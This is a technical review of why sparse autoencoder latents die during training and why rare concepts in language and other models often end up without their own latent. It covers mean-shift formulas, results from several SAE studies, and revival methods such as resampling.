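Simon and colleagues explain most of the deaths they observed by the average activation. Let $\mu$ be the mean activation vector over all tokens and $w_i$ the encoder weights of latent $i$. The biases start at zero, so the pre-activation splits into two parts:

$$z_i = \underbrace{w_i\cdot\mu}_{\text{shift}} + \underbrace{w_i\cdot(x-\mu)}_{\text{signal}}$$

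The shift is the same for every input, and only the signal varies. Suppose one dimension of the activations is always about 1,000 while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. A latent with a weight of +0.01 on the large dimension gets a shift of +10 and fires on every input, while one with a weight of −0.01 gets a shift of −10 and never fires.

How often this happens depends on the size of the mean relative to the variation around it:

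$$\gamma = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\|\sigma\|}$$

where $\sigma$ is the vector of standard deviations, one for each dimension. Before training, each $w_i$ is a random direction of length one. In $d$ dimensions, the shifts of different latents then follow roughly a normal distribution with standard deviation $\|\mu\|/\sqrt{d}$, and the signal of a typical latent has standard deviation $\|\sigma\|/\sqrt{d}$. The factor $\sqrt{d}$ cancels when we compare the two, so only $\gamma$ matters.

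A latent with a negative shift is dead unless the signal outweighs the shift on at least one input. Over $N$ inputs, the largest signal we can expect is about $C$ standard deviations, where $C = \Phi^{-1}(1-1/N)$ and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the 100,000 inputs that Simon and colleagues used, $C$ is 4.26. The share of latents whose pre-activation is never positive is therefore

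$$P(\text{dead by ReLU}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

TopK sets a higher bar. When $\gamma$ is large, the shifts differ so much between latents that the signal rarely changes their order, and nearly the same $k$ latents rank highest on every input. Among $n$ latents, the bar is then the shift that only a share $k/n$ of them exceed, which lies $t_k = \Phi^{-1}(1-k/n)$ standard deviations above zero. The share that never clears it is

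$$P(\text{dead by TopK}) \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

For example, if $\gamma = 15$, $k = 64$ and $n = 8{,}192$, then $t_k$ is about 2.42. The ReLU formula gives the share of latents that are dead when training starts as $\Phi(-0.28)$, or 39%. The TopK formula gives $\Phi(2.13)$, or 98%, which leaves only about 135 of the 8,192 latents alive. The 98% includes the 39%, because a latent that is never positive never ranks in the top 64 either.

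| $\gamma$ | Never positive | Never in the top 64 | Latents alive, of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 84% | about 1,300 |
| 5 | 20% | 94% | about 480 |
| 15 | 39% | 98.4% | about 135 |
| 50 | 47% | 99.0% | about 80 |
| Limit for very large $\gamma$ | 50% | 99.2% | 64 |

A longer window would include more unusual inputs, but it would reclassify very few of these latents as alive. With 10 million inputs instead of 100,000, $C$ rises only to 5.2, and the two shares at $\gamma = 15$ fall to 36% and 98.1%.

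The formulas describe real models fairly well. Simon and colleagues measured $\gamma$ and the initial death rates for 454 layers across 19 models of language, images, proteins and DNA. The rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the death rate was 0.82 for death by ReLU and 0.89 for death by TopK. They first scaled all tokens to a common length, because differences in length inflate $\sigma$ without changing which latents rank highest. Without this scaling, the correlation in one image model became negative (−0.61).

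The contrast between GPT-2 and AlphaFold3 fits this account. On the GPT-2 layer that Simon and colleagues chose, $\gamma$ is below 1, where the ReLU formula predicts at most about one dead latent in 100,000. On AlphaFold3, $\gamma$ is about 15, and about 98% of the latents were dead at the start of training, as the formula predicts. Subtracting the mean first reduced that to under 5%, which is good evidence that the mean was the cause. Simon and colleagues are less clear about how many AlphaFold3 latents were still dead after training, giving 72% in one place and 98% in another.

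The formulas assume that the signal follows a normal distribution, but some layers produce extreme values more often than a normal distribution would. In one layer of the protein model ESM3, the largest signal for a typical latent was 8 standard deviations, compared with the 4.3 expected under a normal distribution. Layers like this had 5 to 15% fewer latents dead by ReLU than the formula gives, because a few unusual inputs were enough to switch on some latents that would otherwise have been dead.

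A large mean can also kill latents after training has started. The latents most aligned with the mean first grow to reconstruct it and then shrink. As they shrink, the activation needed to enter the top $k$ falls, which lets other latents in, but the same downward pressure pushes some permanently below zero. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, the share of latents that were never positive rose by 76 percentage points during this phase, nearly cancelling a 79-point fall in the share killed by TopK.

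### When activations vary in only a few directions

Subtracting the mean worked on the main layer of every model that Simon and colleagues tested except Evo1, a model of DNA sequences. About 96% of Evo1's latents were dead at the start, and subtracting the mean only lowered that to 73%. About 58% were dead after training.

Evo1's activations have 4,096 dimensions, but four directions account for 99% of their variance. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the pre-activation of latent $i$ has variance

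$$w_i^\top \Sigma\, w_i$$

so latents that happen to line up with the four dominant directions vary far more than the rest. They take the top places on almost every input, and the others never get in. The alive latents had 2.9 times the median variance of the dead ones. Simon and colleagues then evened out the variance between directions in small steps, and the dead share fell steadily to zero.

The problem is less severe in the earliest layers of four other models, where 21 to 26% of latents were dead at the start with the mean removed. In all five cases, the effective number of directions in which the activations varied was below 2% of the available dimensions.

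Low-rank death is plausibly linked to rarity. A concept of strength $a$ present on a small share $p$ of tokens adds about $pa^2$ to the variance along its direction. Directions used only by rare concepts therefore have low variance, and latents that start out along them are at a disadvantage. But a latent needs to rank in the top $k$ only once to get a gradient, and a strong instance of the rare concept could be enough. Simon and colleagues found that some low-variance latents survived by peaking on inputs where the dominant latents were only moderately active, but they didn't test whether rare concepts were involved.

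### Overlapping directions

*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) attributes dead latents to overlap between the dictionary's directions. For a fixed dictionary and input, finding the latent activations that minimize the L1 loss normally takes many steps of computation, but an SAE's encoder has to approximate them in a single step.

This is hard when directions overlap. If two directions of length one have cosine similarity $c$, a disturbance of size $\delta$ in the input can change their best activations by up to

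$$\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{1-c}}$$

as long as both stay active. That is 3 times the disturbance at $c = 0.9$ and 10 times at $c = 0.99$. To follow such abrupt changes, the encoder would need very large weights, which gradient descent tends not to produce. Chaudhry and colleagues argue that training instead pushes the unstable latents below the ReLU threshold, where they stay. They call this feature starvation. Under TopK, they argue, overlapping latents compete for the same places and the same few keep winning.

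Their remedy, which they call an adaptive elastic net, makes two changes to the L1 design. It adds a penalty on squared activations, which limits how abruptly the best activations can change, and it gives each latent its own L1 penalty based on how active that latent has been. They compared it with a plain TopK SAE without any revival method.

The synthetic test used 1,024 concept directions in 256 dimensions, each made by mixing a random direction for that concept with one direction that all concepts shared. Each sample contained 16 concepts, picked with equal probability. Few latents died when there was no shared direction, but almost all the TopK latents died when the average cosine similarity between concepts was about 0.9.

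| Data | Latents active per input, approximate | Dead, TopK | Dead, adaptive elastic net | Variance explained, TopK | Variance explained, adaptive elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, similarity 0.9 | 16 | 97.7% | 40.9% | 47% | 51% |
| Pythia 70M | 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% | 68% | 63% |
| Pythia 70M | 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 76% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 51% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 66% | 47% |

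The synthetic result does not isolate the effect of overlap, because the shared direction also gives the data a large mean. With the published settings, raising the similarity from 0 to 0.9 raises $\gamma$ from about 0.1 to about 9. If the SAE has one latent per concept, Simon and colleagues' formulas then predict that about 95% of latents are dead at the start of training under TopK and about 30% under ReLU. Chaudhry and colleagues found 97.7% and 40.9% after training. The mean could therefore account for most of what they attribute to overlap. Repeating the test with the mean subtracted would help to separate the two.

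The results on language models are also inconclusive. On Llama, the TopK dictionary had more dead latents and more overlap between its directions by every measure reported. On Pythia with 32 active latents, it again had more dead latents, but most of its directions overlapped less. Nine in ten of its latents had a nearest-neighbour similarity below about 0.33, compared with 0.63 for the adaptive elastic net. Overlap among learned directions is also an imperfect measure of overlap among the model's concepts, because an SAE can learn the same direction twice.

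### Whether rarity kills latents

A latent that is dead from the start never detected any concept, rare or common. Its direction is random, and in 4,096 dimensions a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.016 with any given concept. The artificial data in both studies confirm that latents can die even when no concept is rare. Simon and colleagues activated 5 of 100 concepts in each sample, chosen uniformly, and Chaudhry and colleagues' concepts each appeared in about 1.6% of samples. Most latents still died in the severe cases.

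The latents that survive the start are a slightly biased sample. They point slightly towards the mean activation, and a concept contributes to the mean in proportion to how often it occurs. In AlphaFold3's 384 dimensions, a latent needs a cosine similarity of only about 0.11 with the mean to be alive at the start, so most of its direction is still random and can change in training.

The mean also can't explain why the dead share in Templeton and colleagues' language-model dictionaries rose from 2% at 1 million latents to 65% at 34 million. The ReLU formula doesn't include dictionary size, so it gives the same initial death rate for both. Something during training must account for the increase.

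Some latents may die because they fire too rarely. With at most 300 latents active per token, the average latent can fire on up to about 1 in 3,300 tokens in the smallest dictionary, but on only about 1 in 113,000 in the largest. Chaudhry and colleagues similarly suggest that the latents that stayed dead on Llama under their own method may be highly specialized ones that training was too short to activate. Both points are what we would expect if rarity contributed to latent death, but neither shows that the dead latents would have represented rare concepts.

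#### Few firings and noisy updates

A latent that rarely fires has a problem similar to that of a code that is rarely selected, because the shared bias and the competing latents keep changing between its updates. Its updates are also noisier. In a batch of 4,096 tokens, a latent that fires on 1% of tokens fires about 41 times, and its gradient averages over those tokens. When a latent that fires on 1 in 100,000 tokens gets an update, the update usually depends on a single token.

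Adam, the optimizer that both groups used for SAE training, can make this worse. It divides a running average of a weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of its squared gradient. With the usual settings, the average in the numerator covers about 10 steps and the one in the denominator about 1,000. After a long silence, the denominator is close to zero, and the next firing causes an unusually large update. If a latent fires once every $T$ steps with the same gradient each time, each firing moves its weights by a total of about

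$$\eta\,\sqrt{\frac{1-0.999^{\,T}}{0.001}}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. A latent that fires at every step moves by $\eta$ per firing, one that fires every 100 steps by about $10\eta$, and one that has been silent for many thousands of steps by about $32\eta$. In batches of 4,096 tokens, most of this effect is present once a latent fires less than once in 4 million tokens.

A large update could improve the latent, but it could also make it stop firing again. Simon and colleagues describe the second possibility, which earlier work had identified, but don't test it. They cite a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues that substantially reduced this kind of death by using a version of Adam that updates its averages only when a latent has a gradient. This is the most direct evidence that infrequent firing itself can cause latents to die. But it concerns how often latents fire, and a latent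 can fire rarely because it is badly placed as well as because its concept is rare.

#### What the sparsity penalty selects against

It seems natural that a sparsity penalty would remove rare concepts first, but the standard L1 penalty doesn't do this directly. Suppose a latent points exactly along a concept of strength $a$ that is present on a share $p$ of tokens, and fires with activation $z$ when the concept is present. Its contribution to the average loss is

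$$p\left[(a-z)^2+\lambda z\right]$$

The best activation is $z = a-\lambda/2$, so the latent is worth keeping whenever $a > \lambda/2$. The frequency $p$ multiplies both the reduction in reconstruction error and the penalty, so it cancels. The penalty therefore removes weak concepts, whether they are rare or common.

A concept's frequency matters again if its latent also fires by mistake. If the concept appears on 1 in 100,000 tokens and the latent misfires on 1 in 1,000, the latent gets about 100 updates from mistakes for every update from the concept. Most of these updates push its activation down. Training can remove the mistakes and keep the latent if the concept activates it clearly more strongly than the mistakes do. Otherwise the latent may die, and a latent for a more common concept with the same rate of mistakes would be more likely to survive. This is a reason to expect some bias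 against rare concepts, although the experiments on the penalty didn't record which latents died.

Chaudhry and colleagues' adaptive penalty does depend on frequency. It compares each latent's average activation over all tokens with that of the most active latents, and a rare concept has a low average even if it is strong when present. With the settings they used on Llama, a latent whose average is a hundredth of that reference gets 10 times the base penalty, while the most active latents can get as little as a hundredth of the base penalty. One of their appendices describes larger penalties for frequently active latents, which contradicts their formula.

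If the formula is right, their method leaves fewer dead latents but puts heavier penalties on latents that detect rare concepts. The adaptive penalties start only after latents have had time to form, which may protect some of them. But the evaluation covers only reconstruction, overlap and how evenly the latents are used, so it can't show whether the extra latents represent rare concepts or more variants of common ones.

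### One live latent, two concepts

The frequency of concepts can matter even if it has nothing to do with why a latent died. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, study states in which one latent responds to several concepts while another is dead. They simplify the problem by assuming that concepts are so sparse that almost every input contains at most one. The reconstruction loss is then a sum over concepts, and each concept's weight is

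$$M = (\text{frequency with which it occurs alone}) \times (\text{mean squared strength})$$

In their example, two concepts of equal weight lie along the two axes of a plane, at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and the SAE has two latents. One latent is dead. The other responds equally to both concepts and reconstructs each as $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. The total error is 1, although two working latents could reduce it to zero. But the gradient is zero for every weight, so training doesn't change them. Tang and colleagues call this a spurious partial minimum, meaning that changing only the encoder or only the decoder can't reduce the error unless it also changes which concepts activate which latents.

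They present a theorem that such states exist for every feasible division of the concepts among latents that gives at least one latent two or more concepts. As stated, the theorem is too strong, because the proof checks the encoder's gradient only along the encoder's current direction. The theorem fails if the two concepts in the example have different weights.

Let the live latent respond with strength $a$ to the common concept and $b$ to the rare one, with weights $M_1$ and $M_2$. If we fit the best decoder for this encoder, and then the best encoder for that decoder, the ratio of the two responses changes to

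$$\frac{b}{a} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{M_2}{M_1}\cdot\frac{b}{a}$$

With equal weights the ratio stays the same, so the original example is stuck. If the concepts are equally strong but one is 100 times as common, the active latent's relative response to the rare concept falls to 1% of its original value after one round and to 0.01% after two. The active latent ends up representing only the common concept, and the dead latent still gets no gradient.

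This is a small example, and Tang and colleagues' theory doesn't establish how often real training ends in such states. Their simplification also fits language models poorly, because many concepts are usually present in one activation. But the example shows that the second latent could have died for a reason unrelated to either concept, such as a bad random start, and the rare concept would still be the one left without a latent. The rare concept would have to be 10 times as strong as the common one to make up for being 100 times rarer.

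## How common a concept must be to get its own latent

A sparse autoencoder has a fixed number of latents, and the model it is trained on may represent far more concepts than that. If so, some concepts won't get their own latent, and rare ones are the most likely to be left out, even if no latents are dead.

### Dividing latents among concepts

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat SAE training as a problem of dividing a limited number of latents among concepts. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which concept $i$ is present, and $n_i$ the number of latents that the SAE devotes to it. Let $L_i(n_i)$ be the average loss from that concept when it is present, including both the reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty. With $N$ latents in total, the best dictionary minimizes

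$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

The simplest concepts are either absent or present with a strength of 1. Without a latent, the SAE misses such a concept entirely, so $L_i(0)=1$. With one latent, it reconstructs the concept and the only remaining loss is the sparsity penalty, so $L_i(1)=\lambda$. A second latent doesn't reduce the loss further. Giving concept $i$ a latent therefore reduces the total loss by $p_i(1-\lambda)$, and the total loss is lowest when the $N$ latents go to the $N$ most frequent concepts.

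Take five concepts, three latents and $\lambda = 0.1$.

| Concept | Share of inputs | Loss without a latent | Loss with a latent | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 20% | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Legal writing | 10% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Cooking | 5% | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.045 |
| Chess | 1% | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.009 |
| Nerve agents | 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.00009 |

The best dictionary covers code, legal writing and cooking, with a total loss of 0.0451. If the cooking latent represented nerve agents instead, the loss would nearly double, to 0.0900. The best dictionary has no latent for two of the five concepts, even though all its latents are alive and the least active one fires on 5% of inputs. Its reconstruction also looks excellent, with only 3% of the average squared activation missing.

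If one of the three latents dies, the best use of the other two is to cover code and legal writing, so cooking loses its latent. Nothing changes for nerve agents, which already had no latent. When latents are scarce, the concept that loses its latent is the least common one that would otherwise have had one, and it can be much more common than the concepts an auditor is looking for.

Strength also matters. Frequency cancels when the L1 loss decides only whether a latent is better than nothing, but when concepts compete for latents, what counts is the size of the saving, which is

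$$p_i\left(a_i-\frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2$$

In the example, nerve agents are 500 times rarer than cooking, so they would have to be about 21 times as strong to get the latent instead of cooking.

The argument rests on the strong assumptions that each latent responds to only one concept and that the directions of all concepts are at right angles to one another. The second assumption can't hold exactly in a model that uses superposition, because a space with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ such directions. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that real concepts violate these assumptions, but make them to keep the problem manageable. The argument also describes the best possible dictionary, which training may not reach. Some concepts vary continuously, so extra latents keep reducing the loss on them, which could leave even fewer latents for rare concepts.

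Michaud and colleagues also use the argument to explain why SAE loss falls predictably as dictionaries grow. If the $i$-th most common concept has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, the loss that further latents could remove from a dictionary of $N$ latents falls as $N^{-\alpha}$, which is the kind of power law researchers observe. The rarest concept with a latent then has a frequency proportional to $N^{-(1+\alpha)}$, so real dictionaries should have a threshold frequency that falls as the number of latents grows.

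### The threshold in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues looked for such a threshold in their three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. To check for a concept, they gave the model a short prompt such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and noted the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Sonnet then described what each one responds to, and a human rater judged whether any of the descriptions specifically named the concept, or part of it, as the most important thing the latent detects. A latent for mid-20th-century physicists and especially Feynman would just barely count, but one that merely included Feynman as an example of such physicists would not.

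Scaling Monosemanticity found latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs in its largest dictionary. Sonnet could list all the boroughs when asked and could name tens of streets in many of them, so it knew about the boroughs with no identified latent. The true coverage may be somewhat higher, because the method would miss a latent that ranked below fifth or that Sonnet described too vaguely.

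For a more systematic test, they chose 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Each concept had a one-word name with few other common meanings, and the names ranged widely in frequency. They estimated each name's frequency by searching text similar to the SAEs' training data for the name with a space on either side.

Elements that appeared often in this text almost always had a latent, while elements that appeared rarely or not at all did not have one. Larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts. In each dictionary, the frequency at which a concept had a 50% chance of having a latent was similar across all four categories and slightly below one divided by the number of alive latents.

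| Latents in the dictionary | Dead | Alive, approximate | Concepts have a 50% chance of a latent at slightly below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million tokens |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million tokens |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million | 1 in 12 million tokens |

The change in the threshold from one dictionary to the next fits the allocation argument if concepts follow Zipf's law, under which the $N$-th most common concept has a frequency proportional to $1/N$. Templeton and colleagues also speculate about this connection. A steeper distribution would fit less well. With $\alpha = 0.5$, for example, going from 1 million to 12 million alive latents should lower the threshold about 40-fold, but it fell only about 12-fold.

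The threshold's exact position is less certain than how it moves. Searching for a name between two spaces misses cases where a comma or full stop follows the name, as well as passages that discuss the concept without naming it. It also produces false matches, such as other uses of the word "lead" in a search for the element. Different counting rules could therefore shift all three thresholds up or down together.

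#### Rare in which data?

Templeton and colleagues point out that they trained the SAEs on text very similar to Sonnet's training data. A concept that was rare for the SAEs was therefore also rare for Sonnet, and the study can't separate the two effects. Sonnet may represent some rare concepts only weakly or not at all, in which case the dictionary isn't missing anything. The boroughs suggest that this is not the whole explanation, because Sonnet could list all of them. But that doesn't prove that each borough has its own direction in the middle-layer activations the SAEs were trained on.

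If a rare concept lacks a latent because the SAE's training data has too few examples of it, adding more could give it one. If the concept is weak in the studied model, extra examples would still help, but the SAE would need more of them because each would contribute less to the loss.

#### Concepts without a latent of their own

A concept without its own latent may still be present in the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which an SAE could represent by combining a latent for large cities that are not capitals with another for places in New York State.

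The threshold is therefore a more serious problem for auditing than for reconstruction. An auditor who searched the latent descriptions for "New York City" would find nothing, and one who read through the active latents would have to notice that two ordinary ones had fired together. That is fairly easy for a familiar city, but it would be much harder for a hidden objective nobody had thought to look for, because the auditor would not know which combination was significant.

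### What dead latents cost

In the largest dictionary, 12 million of the 34 million latents are alive, and the threshold is about 1 in 12 million tokens. Since the threshold is roughly one over the number of alive latents, it would be about 1 in 34 million if all of them were alive. Dead latents therefore raise the threshold by a factor of about 2.8.

Dead latents raise the threshold much less when there are few of them. If only 7% of these 34 million latents were dead, as in Gao and colleagues' largest dictionary, the threshold would be 1 in 31 million, less than 10% higher than with no dead latents.

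To illustrate the effect on coverage, suppose an auditor's concepts range in frequency from 1 in a million to 1 in a billion tokens, with the same number in each tenfold band. Suppose also that the threshold is a sharp cut-off, although a concept's chance of having a latent actually rises gradually with frequency.

| Dead share of 34 million latents | Threshold | Concepts missing |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 1 in 12 million | 64% |
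| 7% | 1 in 31 million | 50% |
| None | 1 in 34 million | 49% |

In this example, dead latents account for about a quarter of the missing concepts, but about half of the concepts would be missing even if no latent had died. These proportions depend on the assumed range of concept frequencies. Dead latents would account for nearly all of the missing concepts if every concept had a frequency between 1 in 12 million and 1 in 34 million, and for almost none if every concept were rarer than that.

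A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens is well below the threshold in every row, about 80 times too rare for the dictionary as trained and about 30 times too rare for one with no deaths. Templeton and colleagues estimate that a dictionary would need on the order of a billion alive latents to have one specifically for such a concept. If 65% of latents died, it would need nearly 3 billion latents in total.

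Training more latents would also require more data. Templeton and colleagues reason that if learning a concept takes a fixed number of examples, training data must grow in proportion to the number of concepts learned. A concept that occurs once per billion tokens would appear only about 40 times in the 40 billion tokens that Gao and colleagues used for their largest dictionary.

These estimates assume that the number of alive latents determines the threshold. The best evidence is that the three dictionaries' coverage curves roughly coincide when Templeton and colleagues rescale frequency by that number. Rescaling by the total number of latents instead would put the curves for the smallest and largest dictionaries almost a factor of three apart. But there are only three dictionaries, which differ in total size as well as in the share of dead latents, and no experiment here varied the number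 of dead latents alone.

The calculation also assumes that latents saved from death would go to the next most common concepts. They might instead represent finer variants of common concepts that already have latents. In that case, the threshold would hardly move, and a factor of 2.8 would overstate the benefit of preventing latent death.

### Tests where the true concepts are known

The Claude study only observed frequencies, so something else about rare concepts could explain why they lack latents. With artificial data, researchers can vary frequency while keeping the concepts otherwise alike. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created 3,200 concepts as random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 present in each sample. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents, enough for every concept to have one, and set the number of active latents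 to 20. They counted a concept as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it.

In one version of the data, each concept appeared in 1 of every 160 samples. In the other, frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 to 1 in 316,000, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The experiments covered TopK and two alternatives. BatchTopK selects the largest activations across a whole batch instead of on each input, and JumpReLU learns an activation threshold for each latent.

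| SAE design | Concepts recovered, equal frequencies | Concepts recovered, unequal frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% | 9% |
| JumpReLU | 0.1% | 7% |

When some concepts were more common than others, almost all the concepts the SAEs recovered were among the most common. A Matryoshka SAE did slightly better than BatchTopK and JumpReLU on concepts of medium frequency, but it missed some of the most common ones.

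TopK gives the clearest evidence that frequency matters. With the same number of concepts and latents, it recovered nearly all the concepts when they were equally common, but less than half when their frequencies varied. The allocation argument doesn't explain this drop, because under that argument the best dictionary would use the 3,200 latents to cover all 3,200 concepts. Ordinary training can evidently miss rare concepts even when there are enough latents for them.

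The results for BatchTopK and JumpReLU are harder to interpret because both recovered only 3 of the 3,200 concepts even when frequencies were equal, so rarity can't be the main reason they failed. Unequal frequencies helped them by making some concepts common enough to stand out. Their 7% and 9% reflect both a general difficulty in recovering concepts from this data and a preference for common ones.

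#### Good reconstruction with few concepts

With unequal frequencies, BatchTopK and JumpReLU explained 71% of the variance in the data despite recovering so few concepts, because a small number of common concepts makes up most of this data. If the 9% of concepts that BatchTopK recovered were the most common ones, the rarest of them would have a frequency of about 1 in 40, and together they would account for about 60% of all occurrences. On the same assumption, the 43% that TopK recovered would reach down to a frequency of about 1 in 1,100 and account for nearly 99%. The remaining concepts add so little to the average error that missing them would barely change a reconstruction score.

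Korznikov and colleagues don't report how many latents were dead in these runs, and we can't infer the number from the explained variance. When frequencies were equal, BatchTopK and JumpReLU explained 67% of the variance. An SAE could explain about as much with only 200 alive latents, by pointing one in each direction along each of the 100 axes and using the 20 that fire most strongly. The activations in this data are sums of many random directions, so their coordinates roughly follow a normal distribution, and the largest 20 of 100 such coordinates contain about 65% of the total squared length. As many as 3,000 of the 3,200 latents could therefore be dead without lowering the explained variance much. But alive latents that mix several concepts would give the same result, so this doesn't show that any were dead.

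When concepts were equally frequent, probably few TopK latents died. Two random directions are almost never similar enough for one latent to match both, so nearly every latent had to learn a different concept to recover 99.9% of them. When frequencies were unequal, recovery fell to 43%, so at least 57% of the latents either matched no concept or duplicated another latent's match. Some of these may have died, and others may have represented mixtures of concepts. Without a count of dead latents, we can't tell how much of the drop involved death.

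Korznikov and colleagues also ran the same four designs on SynthSAEBench, the benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. With 100 active latents, TopK explained 95% of the variance, and the average similarity between the true concepts and the learned directions was 0.83. Matryoshka explained 84%, but its average similarity was 0.38. These figures don't separate rare concepts from common ones, and Korznikov and colleagues again don't report how many latents were dead.

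#### Whether the loss is inevitable

Rare concepts might be impossible to recover from such data with any method. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested this by varying the number of concepts and how unequal their frequencies were. The data had 768 dimensions, with about 60 concepts present in each sample and between 3,072 and 12,288 concepts in total. The frequency of the $i$-th most common concept was proportional to $i^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ ranging from 0 (all concepts equally common) to 1 (Zipf's law). There were 16 combinations, each with a million samples.

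Ordinary SAEs generally did well when concepts were few and similarly common. Recovery fell sharply as the number of concepts grew and as their frequencies became more unequal. Even when all concepts were equally common, the average similarity between learned and true directions for TopK fell from 0.98 with 3,072 concepts to 0.18 with 12,288.

Choi and colleagues then replaced the SAE's encoder with a procedure that searches for the best latent activations for each input separately. They also corrected the shrinkage caused by the L1 penalty and discouraged similar latents from firing together. This method recovered almost all the concepts in all 16 settings. The data therefore contained enough information to find the rare concepts, but the ordinary SAEs did not use it.

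The encoder matters mostly during training, when it affects the directions the dictionary learns. When Choi and colleagues recalculated the activations for each input using trained TopK dictionaries, the match between recovered and true activations improved from 0.86 to 0.95 in the easiest setting but stayed at 0.02 in the hardest setting with equal frequencies. In that setting, the dictionary had already learned the wrong directions, and recalculating the activations could not correct them.

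These results don't extend to the frequencies in the Claude study. Even in the setting with the most concepts and the most unequal frequencies, the rarest concept appears in very roughly 1 in 2,000 samples, or about 500 times in the training data. The method also had enough latents to represent every concept. A dictionary with only 12 million latents can't give a billion concepts separate latents, however its activations are computed.

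### A rare bird colour

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the output of the image model CLIP for bird photographs, which people had labelled with 312 attributes such as bill shape and breast pattern. For each attribute, they looked for a group of up to three latents whose combined firing best matched the labels.

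One TopK SAE with 256 latents had good matches for cone-shaped bills and brown upperparts. The four images that most strongly activated each of these latents all had the attribute, but none of the top four for purple underparts did. Klotz and colleagues attribute this to the SAE having too little training signal to learn a latent for purple underparts, because very few birds in the collection have them. The failure occurred even though they trained the SAE with an additional loss that encourages dead latents to become useful.

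Rarity is a plausible explanation, but one example can't establish it. With 256 latents for 312 attributes, the dictionary was too small to give each attribute its own latent, and latents can also represent things that nobody labelled. Other attributes failed for different reasons. The latents that matched orange upperparts also responded to birds with orange underparts, which suggests that the SAE had learned the colour without its location. Klotz and colleagues don't report how match quality varies with frequency across all 312 attributes, which would be a much better test.

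Enlarging the dictionary didn't reliably help on this small collection. After correcting for chance matches, BatchTopK's average match was best at 512 latents and got worse in larger dictionaries, while TopK's improved up to 2,048 latents and then declined. BatchTopK's reconstruction error on test images also rose with dictionary size, which Klotz and colleagues interpret as overfitting. More latents can lower the frequency threshold only if the training data contains enough examples of the rarer concepts, and a collection with only a few purple-bellied birds may not have enough of them.

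## What resampling, auxiliary losses and codebook resets bring back

Reviving a dead latent improves a dictionary's coverage only if the latent comes to represent a concept that no other latent represents. A revived latent that duplicates a common concept lowers the share of dead latents just as much, so we can't judge from that share alone whether a revival method helps with rare concepts. We also need to look at how each method chooses a new direction for a dead latent.

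### Codebook resets

In vector quantization, the simplest reset moves each unused code onto an encoder output picked at random from the current batch, which gives the code a good chance of being used. But random picks mostly land on common inputs. Lu and colleagues' VQ-VAE left about 990 of its 1,024 codes unused. Resetting them this way would put about 99 codes on a type of input that makes up 10% of the data, while a type that makes up 1 in 100,000 inputs would have about a 1% chance of getting even one.

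Another kind of reset copies a code already in use and adds a little noise, so that two codes divide the inputs that one had before. A rare type of input without its own code can gain one this way only if the code it shares with other inputs is copied and the split happens to separate it from them.

### Resampling

Bricken and colleagues used a more selective method for SAEs, which they call resampling. Their training runs lasted a million steps, with 8,192 activation vectors per step. The method works as follows:

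1. After 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 steps, find the latents that haven't fired in the last 12,500 steps.
2. Calculate the SAE's loss on 819,200 randomly chosen inputs.
3. For each dead latent, draw one of these inputs with a probability proportional to the square of its loss.
4. Set the latent's decoder column to that input, scaled to length one. Point the encoder weights the same way, with a fifth of the average length among alive latents, and set the encoder bias to zero.
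5. Reset the optimizer's running averages for the changed weights.

The new latent's small encoder weights make it fire only weakly at first, which limits disruption to the rest of the SAE. Resampling still caused sudden jumps in the loss, and doing it too often made training diverge.

Squaring the loss strongly favours badly reconstructed inputs. The loss is already mostly a squared distance, so an input whose reconstruction is twice as far off is up to 16 times as likely to be drawn. This should help rare concepts that the SAE misses, but only if they appear among the 819,200 inputs. For a concept present on one token in 10 million, the chance of that is

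$$1-(1-10^{-7})^{819{,}200} \approx 8\%$$

per round, or about 28% over all four rounds, no matter how badly the SAE reconstructs it. The same concept would appear about 800 times in the 8 billion vectors of the full training run.

If the concept does appear once, resampling still has to pick that input for a dead latent. Each draw picks it with a probability of about $R^2/819{,}200$, where $R$ is the loss on that input divided by the typical (root mean square) loss. If the SAE explains 90% of the variance and all inputs are about equally far from the mean, an input that the SAE fails to reconstruct at all has an $R$ of about 10. With 1,000 dead latents, the chance of drawing that input at least once would then be 11%.

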